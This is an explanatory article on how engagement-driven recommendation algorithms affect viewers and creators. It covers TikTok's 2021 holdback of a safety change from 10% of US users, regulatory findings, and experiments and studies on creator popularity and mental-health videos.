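In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding people with repetitive and potentially harmful videos, but kept about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people, on the old version. Outside researchers can't run this kind of experiment. Olivia Carville of Bloomberg Businessweek reported it in 2026 from an internal document under court seal.

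The document reviews the account of a 16-year-old boy in the control group, who had died by suicide. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the document, the account received thousands of videos about sadness, hopelessness, loneliness and suicide. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* quotes the document's statement that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". TikTok responded to the report by saying that it is committed to user safety, according to The Next Web.

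TikTok kept the control group to measure how much the safeguard reduced daily active users, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026). The internal review described this as a tradeoff between users' safety and measuring the effect on core metrics. This is unusually direct evidence that a platform weighed a safety feature against engagement, though it doesn't show how large the reduction was.

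Holding a feature back from some users is normal, and long experiments at YouTube and Facebook showed why short tests can mislead. In a letter published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, she and Senator Richard Blumenthal accept that testing for effectiveness is common, but object that TikTok seemed fixated on engagement and that the control group included minors.

The group was also far larger than needed to answer the question. If half of all users open the app on a given day, a random group of 15 million would be enough to estimate that share to within about 0.03 percentage points, and 1.5 million would be enough to estimate it to within 0.08. The internal review recommended cutting the group to below 1% of users.

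One death can't show what the old algorithm caused, because some people in any group of 15 million will die by suicide whatever they watch. But if TikTok assigned users to the two groups at random, comparing their rates of distress or self-harm would have given far better evidence than any cohort study, because the groups would have differed only in how the feed handled repetitive content.

### Compulsive use in company documents and in law

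Earlier documents, made public through a legal complaint, concern a tool that lets teenagers limit their time on TikTok. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 in TikTok's tests, a drop of 1.4%. A project manager wrote that the aim was to improve public trust through media coverage, "not to reduce the time spent".

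Michigan Public (2024) reports that TikTok's documents also included an acknowledgment that compulsive use interferes with sleep, work, school and relationships. The opposing side in a lawsuit picks the passages that suit its case, so one employee's remark may not reflect company policy, though the figure for the time limit is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

In February 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, as Stokel-Walker reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). TikTok said it would contest the findings. ContentGrip's *EU targets TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, and push alerts* lists the recommender alongside those three features and puts the maximum fine at 6% of global annual turnover.

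A US court case in 2026 also ended with Meta and YouTube found negligent over one woman's social media addiction, according to Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026). Regulators and courts can judge a whole design without working out how much each part contributed, so neither decision establishes how much of the harm would remain if the same endless feed ranked videos by something other than engagement.

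### Showing people less popular creators

Ranking also affects creators, many of whom are viewers too. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on a video platform that had more than 380 million daily users in 2023. For eight days in January 2021, a tenth of users received no recommendations from a random 15% of the most popular creators (fewer than one creator in 2,000). Another tenth served as the control group.

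The researchers analysed 100,000 people who had both watched and uploaded a video in the previous month. The typical creator recommended to treated users had about 26% fewer followers. These users watched for 1.34% less time and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their videos drew no less engagement over the next two years, so the extra uploads were apparently no worse than usual.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that people had more time to make videos, or that seeing less famous creators made success look more attainable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Users uploaded on about 15% of days, so if they posted one video each time, the increase is about one extra video per person every 250 days. Someone who normally watches for an hour a day would have saved over three hours in that period, which is plenty of time to make a short clip.

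A platform that judged A/B tests by watch time would reject recommending less popular creators, even if users uploaded more as a result. To weigh the extra uploads against the lost watch time, Zeng and colleagues built a model in which popular creators make watching more enjoyable but discourage uploading, depending on how far their popularity exceeds the user's own. For several groups of users, the best creators to recommend under the model were less popular than those the platform recommended. This result depends on how much an extra upload is worth to the platform compared with a minute of watching.

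The experiment covers only people who already made videos. It doesn't show whether a different feed would turn viewers into creators, or whether the extra uploads would continue after the first week.

### Whether creators adapt to the ranking

There is less evidence that creators change the length, tone or topic of their videos to suit the ranking. The most direct account is still YouTube's own 2012 report that some creators were shortening their videos and others were lengthening them.

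Research on mental health videos gives clearer evidence of which videos get engagement than of how creators respond. *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok* (Rainer and Beyens, 2026) compared 210 videos about the symptoms of depression with the diagnostic criteria. Accuracy averaged 1.21 out of 4, and videos by medical professionals did not score significantly higher than those by other people. More accurate videos got no more likes, comments, saves and shares than less accurate ones, but videos with emotional appeals, personal stories or background music got more.

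A creator who wanted engagement would therefore have good reason to add music and emotion, and little reason to check the diagnostic criteria. Accuracy doesn't seem to reduce engagement, so professionals could adopt the same style and stay accurate. But the study only shows what existing videos have in common, and doesn't track whether creators changed their style after seeing the numbers.

*Motivations, Experiences, and Perceived Consequences of Repeated Mental Health–Related Content Creation* (Tang and Zhou, 2026) reports interviews with 20 young Chinese women who had posted repeatedly about their own mental health, mostly on Rednote (also called Xiaohongshu). Audience feedback affected how the women felt and what they made next. They had begun posting to meet emotional needs and to find meaning in their illness, so seeking engagement was not their only motive.

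The women were responding to an audience, and a recommender helps determine who is in it. Its ranking could therefore influence what people make even if they never think about the algorithm. To measure this, a platform could randomly assign creators different weights on watch time in the ranking of their videos, then compare the length, tone and topics of what they uploaded over the following months.
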